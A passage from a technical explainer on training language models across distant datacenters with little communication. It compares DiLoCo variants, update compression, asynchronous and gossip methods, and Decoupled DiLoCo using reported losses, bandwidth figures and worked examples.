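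The overlap only works if training tolerates updates that arrive late. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, the researchers varied the delay from 1 to 20 steps. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They recommend at most 5 steps, because longer delays hardly improved utilisation in their simulation of the 100-billion-parameter model. At 4.9 seconds per step, a 5-step delay gives each fragment about 25 seconds to arrive.

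Training the whole model during an exchange is important. A rival method trains only the layers due for the next exchange and freezes the others. Doing this in Streaming DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.21.

### How the interval affects quality

Charles and colleagues tested synchronisation intervals of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results, probably because an outer gradient from a single step is small and noisy. From 5 steps upwards, the loss rose slowly as the interval grew.

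The rise was smaller for larger models, as it also was in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments. The table gives the final loss of models trained with two copies and 4-bit updates.

| Parameters | Data-parallel | H = 30 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| 200 million | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| 500 million | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 1 billion | 2.49 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| 4 billion | 2.25 | Not tested | 2.26 |

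At an interval of 100, the gap to data-parallel training shrinks from 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.01 for the two largest. A gap of 0.01 is close to the rounding error but can still represent a noticeable amount of compute.

At least two things could explain why larger models tolerate longer intervals. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that averaging weights causes less interference in larger models. Larger models also train with lower learning rates, so each step changes the weights less and the copies should drift apart more slowly. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for two copies, the best inner learning rate for a model ten times as large is about a sixth as high.

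The learning rate also falls during a run, which suggests that sites could exchange updates less often towards the end. AutoLoCo does this by measuring how far the copies have moved and how well they agree, and lengthening the interval between exchanges when these measures allow. In the test with eight copies, it reduced the number of exchanges from 100 to 73 and the loss from 2.802 to 2.784, still well above the 2.723 of data-parallel training. To lower the loss, He and colleagues also had to adjust the outer optimizer to suit the changing interval. In a smaller test with four copies, longer intervals alone raised the loss slightly, from 2.825 to 2.831.

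A developer who changes the interval in plain DiLoCo should also adjust the outer optimizer, because the best outer learning rate rises with the interval and with the number of sites. This rate hardly depends on model size, so the developer can tune it on small models.

Some comparisons with data-parallel training understate how much splitting a run harms training, because DiLoCo's outer step can improve training even at a single site. With 2.4 billion parameters and an interval of 30 steps, Charles and colleagues measured a loss of 2.326 for data-parallel training, 2.323 for DiLoCo with two copies and 2.317 for DiLoCo with one. Splitting the run therefore raised the loss by 0.006, even though two copies still beat data-parallel training. With 10 billion parameters, one and two copies both reached 2.086, against 2.090 for data-parallel training, so splitting had no measurable effect on loss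 at that size.

### What happens after pre-training

All these losses come from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general text. Developers then train the model on conversations and worked examples to turn it into a useful assistant. A model that looks nearly as good after pre-training could still benefit less from this later training.

Acker, Becker and colleagues reported such a failure in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Nanochat is a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They used it to train eight copies of a 550-million-parameter model, synchronising them every 100 steps in pre-training and every 30 afterwards.

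After pre-training, the DiLoCo model already had a lower combined benchmark score than the data-parallel model (0.179 against 0.207). After the later stages, it scored 25% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the data-parallel model scored 33%. Guessing at random among the four options would also score 25%. Switching from DiLoCo to data-parallel training after pre-training still produced a score of 25%. The researchers suspect that the copies of the model came to represent language in different ways, which averaging could not reconcile.

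The interval was probably not the only reason that pre-training loss in the nanochat setup was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data-parallel training. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight copies and an interval of 30 steps. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, going from 30 steps to 100 added just 0.03 to the loss for a similar model with four copies. The nanochat settings may have contributed, because the researchers based them on experiments with AdamW, whereas nanochat also uses Muon.

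Decoupled DiLoCo reports better results with much larger models. It compares DiLoCo and data-parallel models with 5 billion parameters, each pre-trained on a trillion tokens and then given the same further training. The two scored about the same on a multilingual test and a coding test. DiLoCo did worse on MMLU-Pro, with 18.6 against 21.4, and much better on mathematics, with 35.4 against 23.8. The advantage in mathematics may be partly luck, since a second DiLoCo model, trained with simulated hardware failures, scored 28.7. The paper concludes that later training does not close a gap left by pre-training, so DiLoCo has to match data-parallel training during pre-training.

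Using DiLoCo for the later training itself can also lower a model's scores. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, on about 200,000 conversations. With eight copies and an exchange every 100 steps, DiLoCo scored 15.2% on a coding test, compared with 25.6% for data-parallel training. AutoLoCo recovered most of the difference, scoring 22.6% with a quarter fewer exchanges. The run lasted only 6,490 steps, so plain DiLoCo had just 65 exchanges to bring the copies back together.

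## Sending fewer bits in each exchange

Compressing the update makes each exchange smaller, so it lowers peak traffic as well as average traffic, whereas synchronising less often lowers only the average. In the earlier example of two sites that exchange updates every 100 steps over a link of 8 gigabits per second, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shortens the wait from 10 seconds to 2.5 and raises compute utilisation from 91% to 98%.

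Compression ratios depend on the baseline. A 4-bit update is one-eighth the size of a 32-bit update but one-quarter the size of a 16-bit one. The ratios below are relative to 16 bits per weight unless otherwise noted.

### Ways to shrink an update

Quantisation lowers the precision of each number. The sender chooses a small set of levels and replaces each number with a code for the nearest level. A two-bit code allows four levels, and a four-bit code allows 16. The receiver also needs a scale to turn the codes back into numbers, but a block of numbers can share one scale.

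Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. In its most common form, top-k, a site sends only the k values furthest from zero, and the receiver treats the rest as zero. The site must also send each value's position, which can take more bits than the value itself. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) divides each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends, for example, the 128 furthest from zero in each block. It compresses each value to 2 bits, but each position still takes about 6.6 bits.

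Low-rank compression replaces a large matrix of changes with two thin matrices whose product approximates it. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones have 64 columns each, the thin ones together contain 1/32 as many numbers. Frequency-based compression describes a block of numbers as a sum of waves and sends only the strongest waves.

All these methods lose information. With error feedback, a site stores the difference between the update before compression and the compressed version it sent, then adds that difference to its next update.

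### A worked example

Suppose a model has four weights, and a site's outer gradient is (0.90, −0.35, 0.25, 0.10) in three rounds running.

With 2-bit quantisation and the levels −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the site sends (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The last value is three times the correct value of 0.10, and without error feedback the same error recurs every round. With error feedback, the site records that it sent 0.20 too much for the last weight and subtracts this in the second round. The result is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, which rounds to −0.3. That is 0.20 too low, so in the third round the site sends 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.3. The three values sent add up to 0.3, the correct total.

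Now suppose the site uses top-k with k = 1. Without error feedback, it sends 0.90 every round, and the other three weights never change. With error feedback, their remainders grow. The second weight's remainder reaches −0.70 in the second round and −1.05 in the third, when its magnitude exceeds 0.90 and the site sends it.

| Total over three rounds | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
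| True outer gradients | 2.70 | −1.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2-bit | 2.70 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2-bit with error feedback | 2.70 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Top-1 | 2.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-1 with error feedback | 1.80 | −1.05 | 0 | 0 |

Error feedback makes top-k delay smaller updates instead of discarding them. After three rounds, the site still holds back 0.90 for the first weight, 0.75 for the third and 0.30 for the fourth. Storing these unsent amounts normally requires one extra number per weight in memory.

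### How low the precision can go

Douillard and colleagues tested quantisation on a 500-million-parameter model trained with Streaming DiLoCo. Cutting each transmitted number from 32 bits to 4 had no measurable effect on the loss. Their 4-bit numbers consist of a sign and a 3-bit exponent, so the levels are powers of two. The sites use 32-bit arithmetic to add up the updates they receive, so only the transmission loses detail. The 400-fold saving in their 1-billion-parameter run is relative to 16-bit data-parallel training.

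Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, also found that cutting each value to 4 bits did no harm, with or without error feedback. They trained eight copies of a 416-million-parameter model, exchanging updates every 30 steps. At 2 bits, evenly spaced quantization levels did serious damage, which error feedback only partly repaired, but levels fitted to the distribution of the values worked well.

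MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon in place of AdamW as the inner optimizer. Muon evens out each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. In early tests with 220 million parameters, MuLoCo with 2-bit updates and error feedback reached a lower loss than ordinary DiLoCo with 16-bit updates, while sending an eighth as much data. It needed no more memory, because Muon keeps one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, and the stored errors fit in the space saved.

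Some of that advantage comes from Muon being a better optimizer at any precision. The advantage also may not hold at larger scale. With 15 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, MuLoCo ended with a higher loss than DiLoCo (1.917 versus 1.906), although the researchers had extrapolated the settings for these runs instead of tuning them. Their scaling runs used uncompressed updates, so the evidence for 2-bit compression comes only from the small models.

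One bit per value seems to be too few for a whole training run. *Sign compression for Muon* (2026) reviews methods that send only the sign of each number. Sign-only updates are biased, so their errors don't simply average out, and researchers have tried to correct this with error feedback, momentum or random rounding. Sarfi and colleagues found that 2-bit values in their sparse updates did as well as 32-bit values, but cutting them to 1 bit raised the loss from 2.70 to 4.79, even with error feedback.

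### Why dropping values failed, and how SparseLoCo made it work

Douillard and colleagues had much less success leaving values out. Setting part of the outer gradient to zero made the model significantly worse, especially when they chose the values at random. These tests did not use error feedback. Thérien and colleagues found that adding it helped, but quality still fell quickly as the sites sent fewer values. They concluded that 2-bit quantisation was more attractive than sending only the largest 5% or 10% of the values.

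Sarfi and colleagues attribute the problem to DiLoCo's outer momentum. They hypothesize that the outer optimizer keeps pushing the model in the direction of the few large values it has received, until these dominate later updates. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback instead. The error store builds up a record of past outer gradients, much as momentum does, and the site multiplies it by 0.95 each round so that old values fade.

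In a test of this idea on a 512-million-parameter model, removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When each site instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every exchange, the loss was 2.761. Error feedback under top-k also deletes the largest entries from its store, so this is fairly good evidence that the store can replace momentum.

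In the main comparison, eight copies of the same model trained on 10 billion tokens and exchanged updates every 15 steps. SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the values, at 2 bits each, and reached a loss of 2.70. Data-parallel training reached 2.69, and DiLoCo with 8-bit updates reached 2.76. Each SparseLoCo update was 17 megabytes, 1/59 the size of a 16-bit gradient and 1/30 the size of the 8-bit DiLoCo update. Sending the same number of values chosen at random gave a loss of 2.98.

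SparseLoCo's lead over DiLoCo was narrower in a larger test with 2 billion parameters, 16 copies and an interval of 50 steps. The losses were 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data-parallel training. In a mixture-of-experts model with 645 million parameters, SparseLoCo nearly matched data-parallel training, with a loss of 2.741 against 2.739, while DiLoCo reached 2.803. Developers have used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, but without a data-parallel run for comparison.

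SparseLoCo can also send the model in fragments, as Streaming DiLoCo does. Splitting a 1-billion-parameter model into three fragments cut the peak size of an exchange from 35 megabytes to 12 and left the loss unchanged at 2.51.

The saving shrinks when there are many sites, but not when there are only two. Sites will usually pick different positions, so the sum of their sparse updates contains more values than any single update. The simplest solution is for every site to receive every other site's update separately. In a ring of 23 sites, each link would then carry 11 sparse updates in each direction, instead of roughly one full-size update. The 59-fold saving would fall to about fivefold. Sarfi and colleagues point out that sites could reduce this traffic by adding overlapping values along the way.

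### DeMo and DeToNATION

DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum, compresses the exchange but keeps it at every step. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe a method in which each copy of the model keeps its own momentum, a running total of past gradients. A step goes as follows:

1. Each copy adds its new gradient to its momentum.
2. It divides the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 and converts each block into frequencies, using the discrete cosine transform.
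3. It sends the k strongest frequencies in each block and subtracts them from its momentum.
4. The copies average what they have received, convert it back and update the weights, using only the sign of each number.

The subtraction serves as error feedback, so DeMo needs no separate store. Without it, training suffered because the copies kept sending the same frequencies.

Peng and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 100 billion tokens each, using both DeMo and data-parallel training with AdamW. At 300 million parameters, DeMo sent 7.5 megabytes per step and AdamW sent 637, or 85 times as much. At 1 billion parameters the ratio was 44, because they had DeMo keep twice as many frequencies. The AdamW figures work out to about two bytes per parameter, so the baseline sends 16-bit values. DeMo matched or beat AdamW on three benchmarks at both sizes.

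Sarfi and colleagues got a less favourable result for DeMo. In their 512-million-parameter test, its best loss was 2.83, much higher than the 2.69 of data-parallel training. The AdamW baseline may explain part of the disagreement, since Peng and colleagues used recommended learning rates for their long runs instead of tuning them. Sarfi and colleagues also found that the frequency transform helped DeMo slightly but made SparseLoCo worse.

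DeMo's other drawback between distant sites is how often it exchanges data. Its individual updates were smaller than SparseLoCo's, but over the whole 512-million-parameter run, each DeMo copy produced about 24 gigabytes of updates, compared with 2.8 gigabytes for SparseLoCo. DeMo also incurs the link's latency at every step.

The original DeMo requires the whole model to fit on one chip, which rules out large models. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with FlexDeMo, which splits the model among the chips of one machine. These chips exchange full gradients over their fast internal connections, and only the selected frequencies are sent between machines. The paper reports a validation loss similar to that of AdamW with full synchronisation in language and vision tasks, and substantially faster training.

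An earlier version of this work, *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), shows that compression can slow training down. The researchers trained a small language model, T5-Small, on two machines connected at 100 megabits per second. A step took 11.4 seconds with AdamW, which sent everything. With FlexDeMo, a step took 1.0 seconds when it sent one frequency per block, but 21.3 seconds when it sent 32.

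*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, by Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, combines DeMo's approach with DiLoCo's long intervals. They exchange only the high-frequency part of the momentum every H steps, and report up to 16 times less communication than baseline DiLoCo. Their abstract doesn't give the baseline's numerical precision, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others here.

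### What training needs from a long-haul fibre link

Engineers normally design long-distance fibre links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging updates through a central hub over 1,000 kilometres of fibre to test whether training needs this reliability.

Most of the measurements come from a toy task using a network with only 22,000 parameters, which Reddy could train to convergence with eight random seeds. After 40 exchanges, the final loss was higher than with a perfect link by 0.4% at 5 bits per value, 1.8% at 4 bits and 5.2% at 3 bits. Going from 16 bits to 5 tripled the number of values one wavelength of light could carry per second.

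Rounding errors accumulated in longer runs. With 4 bits, the increase in loss grew from 1.8% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640. The copies of the model drifted apart because the hub applied its exact update to its own copy while the sites applied the rounded version. When the hub also applied the rounded version, the 4-bit and 5-bit runs showed no increase in loss after 640 exchanges. An analyst should check that a compressed system keeps all its copies identical after each exchange, because a short test may not reveal the drift.

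Random transmission errors are harder to handle because they differ from site to site. Reddy corrected the resulting drift by occasionally sending the exact weights. Errors in the shared scales did much more damage than errors in individual values, since one wrong scale corrupts a block of 32 values. In a language-model test, an error rate of one in a million on the scale bits ended the run.

Missing a few exchanges had little effect on training. On the toy task, the loss rose by 0.8% when each site missed 2% of exchanges, which is within the margin of error, and by 2.4% when each missed 10% in short outages. Missing between a fifth and a quarter of exchanges raised the loss by 6.7% with short outages and 15.9% with long ones. Designing the link for 98% availability would increase its capacity by only 6%, so accepting lower precision is far more useful than accepting missed exchanges.

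Reddy also trained a 70-million-parameter language model from scratch. With 1 bit per value, it did slightly better than with a perfect link, because the 1-bit code shrank each update to 64% of its original size. Shrinking the updates by the same amount on a perfect link gave the same improvement, so the uncompressed baseline had been taking steps that were too large. Any claim that compression improves a model needs this kind of check.

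The language-model result is weak evidence about a full training run. It comes from a single seed and covers only the first 340 exchanges, when the model was far from converged. The same 1-bit code failed on the toy task when training reached convergence. Reddy concludes that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits. All the results come from simulation, with assumed values for signal drift and error correction.

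### Savings multiply, but quality losses interact

A longer interval reduces the number of exchanges, and compression reduces the size of each one, so the two savings multiply:

reduction in average traffic = H × (16 ÷ bits sent per weight)

In the main SparseLoCo test, this gives 15 × 59, or about 890 times less data than 16-bit data-parallel training. For Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run with an interval of 100 steps, 4-bit updates would reduce the average data rate from 2.4 terabits per second to 0.6. No one has tested how that would affect a model with 72 trillion parameters.

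Quality losses don't combine as simply. The table shows the final loss of Sarfi and colleagues' 512-million-parameter model, trained with eight copies, for different intervals between exchanges and shares of values sent. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.69.

| Share of values sent | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
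| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 100% (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |

With an interval of 15, cutting the share from 25% to 3.12% lowers the loss by 0.07. Lengthening the interval from 15 to 100 while keeping the share at 25% raises the loss by 0.05. Making both changes gives a loss of 2.96, compared with the 2.75 that would result if the two effects added up.

Over a longer interval, more of the weights change meaningfully, so a fixed share of values captures less of the update. Each site also has fewer chances to send what has built up in its error store. The run lasted only about 2,445 steps, which allows 24 exchanges at an interval of 100. Sending 3.12% each time, a site could send a value for at most three quarters of its weights in the whole run. Large training runs have hundreds of thousands of steps, so combining long intervals with small shares may harm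 them less.

A developer therefore has to choose the interval and the compression together. Sending 0.78% of values every 15 steps gave the same loss (2.79) as sending 6.25% every 50 steps, but each site produced about 0.9 gigabytes of updates instead of 1.5. In this test, frequent, heavily compressed exchanges used the link more efficiently and also had the lower peak.

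## Training without waiting: asynchronous methods and unreliable links

Longer intervals and smaller updates reduce the time that sites spend on exchanges. But in both data-parallel training and DiLoCo, no site can begin the next round until every site has finished the last one. Unless the exchange overlaps with computing, the slowest site and the slowest link set the pace for all of them:

length of a round = H × step time of the slowest site + exchange time over the slowest link

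Suppose three sites exchange updates every 100 steps. Sites A and B need 1 second per step, and site C needs 1.2. The exchange should take 10 seconds, but congestion on the link to C stretches it to 20. Each round lasts 140 seconds, and A and B compute for 100 of them. Average compute utilisation is 76%. It would be 91% if C also took 1 second per step and the exchange took 10 seconds.

Permanent differences in speed between sites are fairly easy to plan for by matching each site's share of the batch to its computing capacity, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run. Congestion, breakdowns and outages are harder because nobody knows in advance which site will be late. Asynchronous training deals with them by letting each site continue without waiting for the others.

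### Applying updates as they arrive

Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, tested an asynchronous form of DiLoCo. A central server holds the shared weights. Each site takes a copy, trains it for H steps and sends back its outer gradient, which the server applies immediately. The site then collects the newest weights and starts again. A fast site may complete several rounds while a slow site completes one.

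The drawback is staleness. If site A starts from version 10 of the weights, and updates from B and C arrive while it is training, the server applies A's update to version 12, even though A computed it for version 10.

Liu and colleagues trained four copies of a 20-million-parameter model, with 50 steps per round. When the server used a plain outer optimizer without momentum, asynchronous training did better than synchronous training. With Nesterov momentum, which DiLoCo relies on, it did clearly worse, reaching a perplexity of 44.27 against 41.35 for synchronous training. It still did worse when all four copies ran at equal speed and returned their updates together, so the main problem was applying the updates one after another instead of averaging them, rather than slow sites.

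An example shows how this disrupts momentum. Suppose four sites return the same outer gradient, Δ, at the same moment. The server has a running total of past outer gradients, v, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and an outer learning rate of η.

| What the server does | Change in the weight | New running total |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the four and takes one step | η × (1.90Δ + 0.81v) | 0.90v + 1.00Δ |
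| Takes four steps in a row | η × (12.14Δ + 2.79v) | 0.66v + 3.44Δ |
| Takes four steps with a quarter of the learning rate | η × (3.04Δ + 0.70v) | 0.66v + 3.44Δ |

Taking four steps makes the total change far too large. A lower learning rate corrects the size, but the newest gradient still counts 60% more than it should. Earlier rounds also lose influence faster, so momentum smooths gradients over a shorter stretch of training. Liu and colleagues think this is part of the explanation but say the precise cause remains unclear.

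Several existing remedies hardly helped, including shrinking stale updates, discarding very stale ones and estimating what a fresh update would have been. Averaging several updates before each outer step worked better, but made early training unstable.

Liu and colleagues combined two remedies of their own. With delayed Nesterov, the server applies each update immediately as a small plain step, but changes the momentum only once every N updates, using their average. With dynamic local updates, slower sites take fewer steps per round so all sites finish at about the same time. If the fastest site takes 50 steps, a site half as fast takes 25.

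Together, these changes lowered perplexity to 41.13 when sites ran at very unequal speeds, slightly better than synchronous DiLoCo. At 150 million parameters, the largest size tested, the asynchronous method reached 17.26 and DiLoCo 17.23. But dynamic local updates work by removing most of the asynchrony, and when all sites are equally fast, the method is identical to DiLoCo. The results are therefore better evidence that training tolerates slightly late updates than that it tolerates very stale ones.

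### Regional servers

Sites in this scheme still have to wait while they exchange data with the server. *HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the time lost to communication and stalls in a simulation with 16 copies of a 70-million-parameter model in four regions. The links between regions carried 0.117 to 0.935 gigabits per second, and the fastest copy ran about eight times as fast as the slowest. Data-parallel training spent 93.7% of its time on communication. DiLoCo with an interval of 32 steps lost 47.5% of its time to stalls, and asynchronous local SGD lost 29.2% to communication with the server.

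HALoS adds a server in each region, and the local copies of the model send it their updates over a fast local network. After 32 updates, the regional server sends the total change to a global server and continues training with its local copies while it waits. When the new global model arrives, the regional server blends it with its own, giving the global version a weight of 25%.

The table compares the methods on a 410-million-parameter model, with each trained until it reached the same loss.

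| Method | Training time (HALoS = 1) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 7.5 | 12.3 billion |
| DiLoCo with fewer steps for slower copies | 3.9 | 10.8 billion |
| Asynchronous local SGD | 2.1 | 16.1 billion |
| HALoS | 1.0 | 11.8 billion |

Having slower copies of the model take fewer steps cut DiLoCo's training time by almost half, without any asynchrony. Asynchronous local SGD was faster still but needed 49% more tokens than this adjusted version of DiLoCo, while HALoS needed 9% more. The sites in a planned run would probably differ in speed by much less than a factor of eight, so they would have less to gain.

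In a longer test, a 160-million-parameter HALoS model needed 223 billion tokens to match a model that ordinary training had produced with 207 billion. HALoS training can also diverge when regions differ in size, as it did with one server per region and two, four, four and six copies in the four regions. Kim and colleagues fixed this by giving every server two copies.

HALoS sends less data between regions because it combines updates locally, so one message replaces 32. A site that trains a single copy of the model already sends one combined update, so HALoS would not further reduce the data it sends.

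### Gossip: averaging with one partner at a time

Gossip methods do not require all sites to combine their updates in every round. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each copy of the model trains on its own for a while and then averages outer gradients with one randomly chosen partner. The pairs change every round, so each copy's progress gradually reaches all the others. An extra term in the outer optimizer pulls the partners' weights towards each other to stop the copies drifting apart.

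One round of random pairing leaves some disagreement between the copies. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give the expected share of the squared distance from the average that remains:

share remaining = (M − 2) ÷ (2 × (M − 1))

For eight copies this is 43%, and it approaches 50% as the number of copies grows. For two copies it is zero, because the only possible pair includes both. In a run with two sites, gossip is therefore the same as averaging all the copies.

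Kolehmainen and colleagues found that a 6.8-billion-parameter model trained with 16 copies reached a perplexity of 16.6 with NoLoCo, 17.3 with DiLoCo and 15.7 with full synchronisation. NoLoCo had an advantage over DiLoCo in this comparison because it exchanged updates every 50 steps, while DiLoCo did so every 100.

In a separate speed test, both methods used an interval of 100. With 32 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and links of 100 megabits per second, a step took an average of 15 seconds with NoLoCo and 62 with DiLoCo. NoLoCo's lead would shrink from about fourfold to about twofold at the interval of 50 from the quality test. Some of the lead may also come from a slow implementation of the all-reduce, because DiLoCo's exchanges took around 100 minutes each, while an efficient ring should need only about 13 minutes to exchange that many 32-bit numbers.

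Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that an efficient all-reduce sends at most about twice as much data as pairwise gossip. They aim instead to reduce the time chips spend waiting. Their method averages the weights across all sites in the background during the next round of training. The sites can also stop to average their latest outer gradients in pairs.

They tested the options on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight copies and an interval of 100, and simulated the utilisation.

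| Method | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Utilisation at 100 Mbit/s | Utilisation at 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Pairwise gossip only | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| Background average only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background average and pairwise exchange | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

At 200 megabits per second, the background average removes all the waiting and raises perplexity by 2.5% compared with DiLoCo. At 100 megabits per second, the average takes longer than the training it overlaps with, so the chips have to wait again. Adding the pairwise exchange at this speed brings utilisation back down to DiLoCo's level.

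Gossip tolerates unreliable links better. If one link fails during an all-reduce, the whole exchange may have to restart, whereas a failed gossip exchange only leaves two copies less well aligned for a round. But imperfect agreement hurts training more as the number of copies grows. With 16 copies and the same total batch, perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 19.99 for DiLoCo and 22.24 for pairwise gossip.

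### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, combines a central server with the fragments of Streaming DiLoCo. Each independent group of chips with its own copy of the model is called a learner. A central synchroniser, or syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. In the experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, one of the model's 24 fragments is due at each step, and its exchange may take up to two steps. The process goes as follows:

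1. Each learner trains continuously. After every step, it sends the syncer a short message saying how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits slightly longer so that more learners can take part. This is the grace window.
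4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and combines their outer gradients, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.
5. It takes the outer step and sends out the new fragment. Each learner swaps it in on arrival and keeps training.

The grace window has to fit into the time that the exchange leaves over:

spare time = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to synchronise the fragment

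With one-second steps, a quorum reached in 0.2 seconds and a synchronisation time of 1 second, the syncer has 0.8 seconds to spare. It uses only part of this time to wait for late learners and keeps the rest as a safety margin. If a slower link increased the synchronisation time to 1.8 seconds, there would be no time left to wait for them.

The weight of each learner's update is its token count multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. Suppose one learner completes 24 steps of a million tokens each. A second learner that completes 12 such steps gets half the first's weight. A third that completes 24 steps of half a million tokens processes the same 12 million tokens as the second, but gets only a quarter of the first's weight because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

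### Learners of unequal speed

The researchers tested the quorum and the grace window on a 2-billion-parameter model, using eight learners split between two generations of Google's chips. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation. They measured goodput, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
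|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 learner | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the syncer usually merged updates from only one learner at a time. This is close to the one-by-one updating that caused trouble for Liu and colleagues, and it seriously harmed the model, especially on vision tasks. Adding a short grace window restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

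The grace window probably didn't produce a better model than full synchronisation, because most of the 0.9-point gain in the text score comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions. But it matched the synchronous model while raising goodput from 84% to 100%, which means 19% more useful computing from the same chips.

### What happens when chips fail

Failures become routine in very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary data-parallel training stops at each failure. An elastic system removes the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster pauses while it reorganises. With Decoupled DiLoCo, only the learner that contains the failed chip pauses.

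*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the following goodput from simulations at that failure rate:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
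| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The fairest comparison at 1.2 million chips is 88% against 58%, since both systems can continue after a failure. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, instead compares 88% with 27%, the figure for training without elasticity.

The failure rate is an arbitrary assumption, and the researchers had only thousands of real chips. To test model quality, they replayed the simulated failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model scored 69.8 on text, compared with 69.7 for a model trained with elastic data-parallel training under the same failures.

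Most of this gain doesn't depend on having several sites. A developer could run eight learners in one building and contain failures just as well. An analyst comparing a multi-site run with a single-site run should therefore assume that both handle failures equally well. Otherwise, the analyst will mistake the benefit of better software for a benefit of using several sites.

Restoring a failed learner can also require more bandwidth than training does. After a long absence, a learner needs a recent copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, which together come to about three numbers per weight. This copy must arrive within 24 steps to avoid delaying the run. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and 16 bits per number, that takes about 10 gigabits per second on top of the normal traffic. If each site has only one learner, the copy has to cross the capped link.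 If a site has several, another learner there could supply the copy over the local network.

### Checking the bandwidth figures

Douillard also says that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second across eight datacenters, compared with 198 for data-parallel training. Both figures match the paper's appendix. They are the bandwidths at which compute utilisation reaches 95% in a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps.

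Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second with 4-bit updates and 3.3 with 16-bit updates, so without the 4-bit compression the reduction is 60-fold instead of 236-fold. That 60-fold reduction comes from exchanging each weight less often and overlapping the exchange with training, as in Streaming DiLoCo. With five-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates and 40 for the baseline.

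The figure of 0.84 gigabits per second looks too low for the settings in the training experiments. Exchanging 5 billion 4-bit numbers among eight sites every 24 steps would average about 1.4 gigabits per second at 95% utilisation. The simulated figure is close to the result if each fragment had the link to itself for two seconds, but two fragments would be sharing it. The figure of 1.9 gigabits per second for two datacenters and 16-bit updates has the same problem, and the average there would be about 3.2. Even with the higher estimate for eight sites, Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 140 times less bandwidth than data-parallel training.

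### What asynchrony saves under a cap

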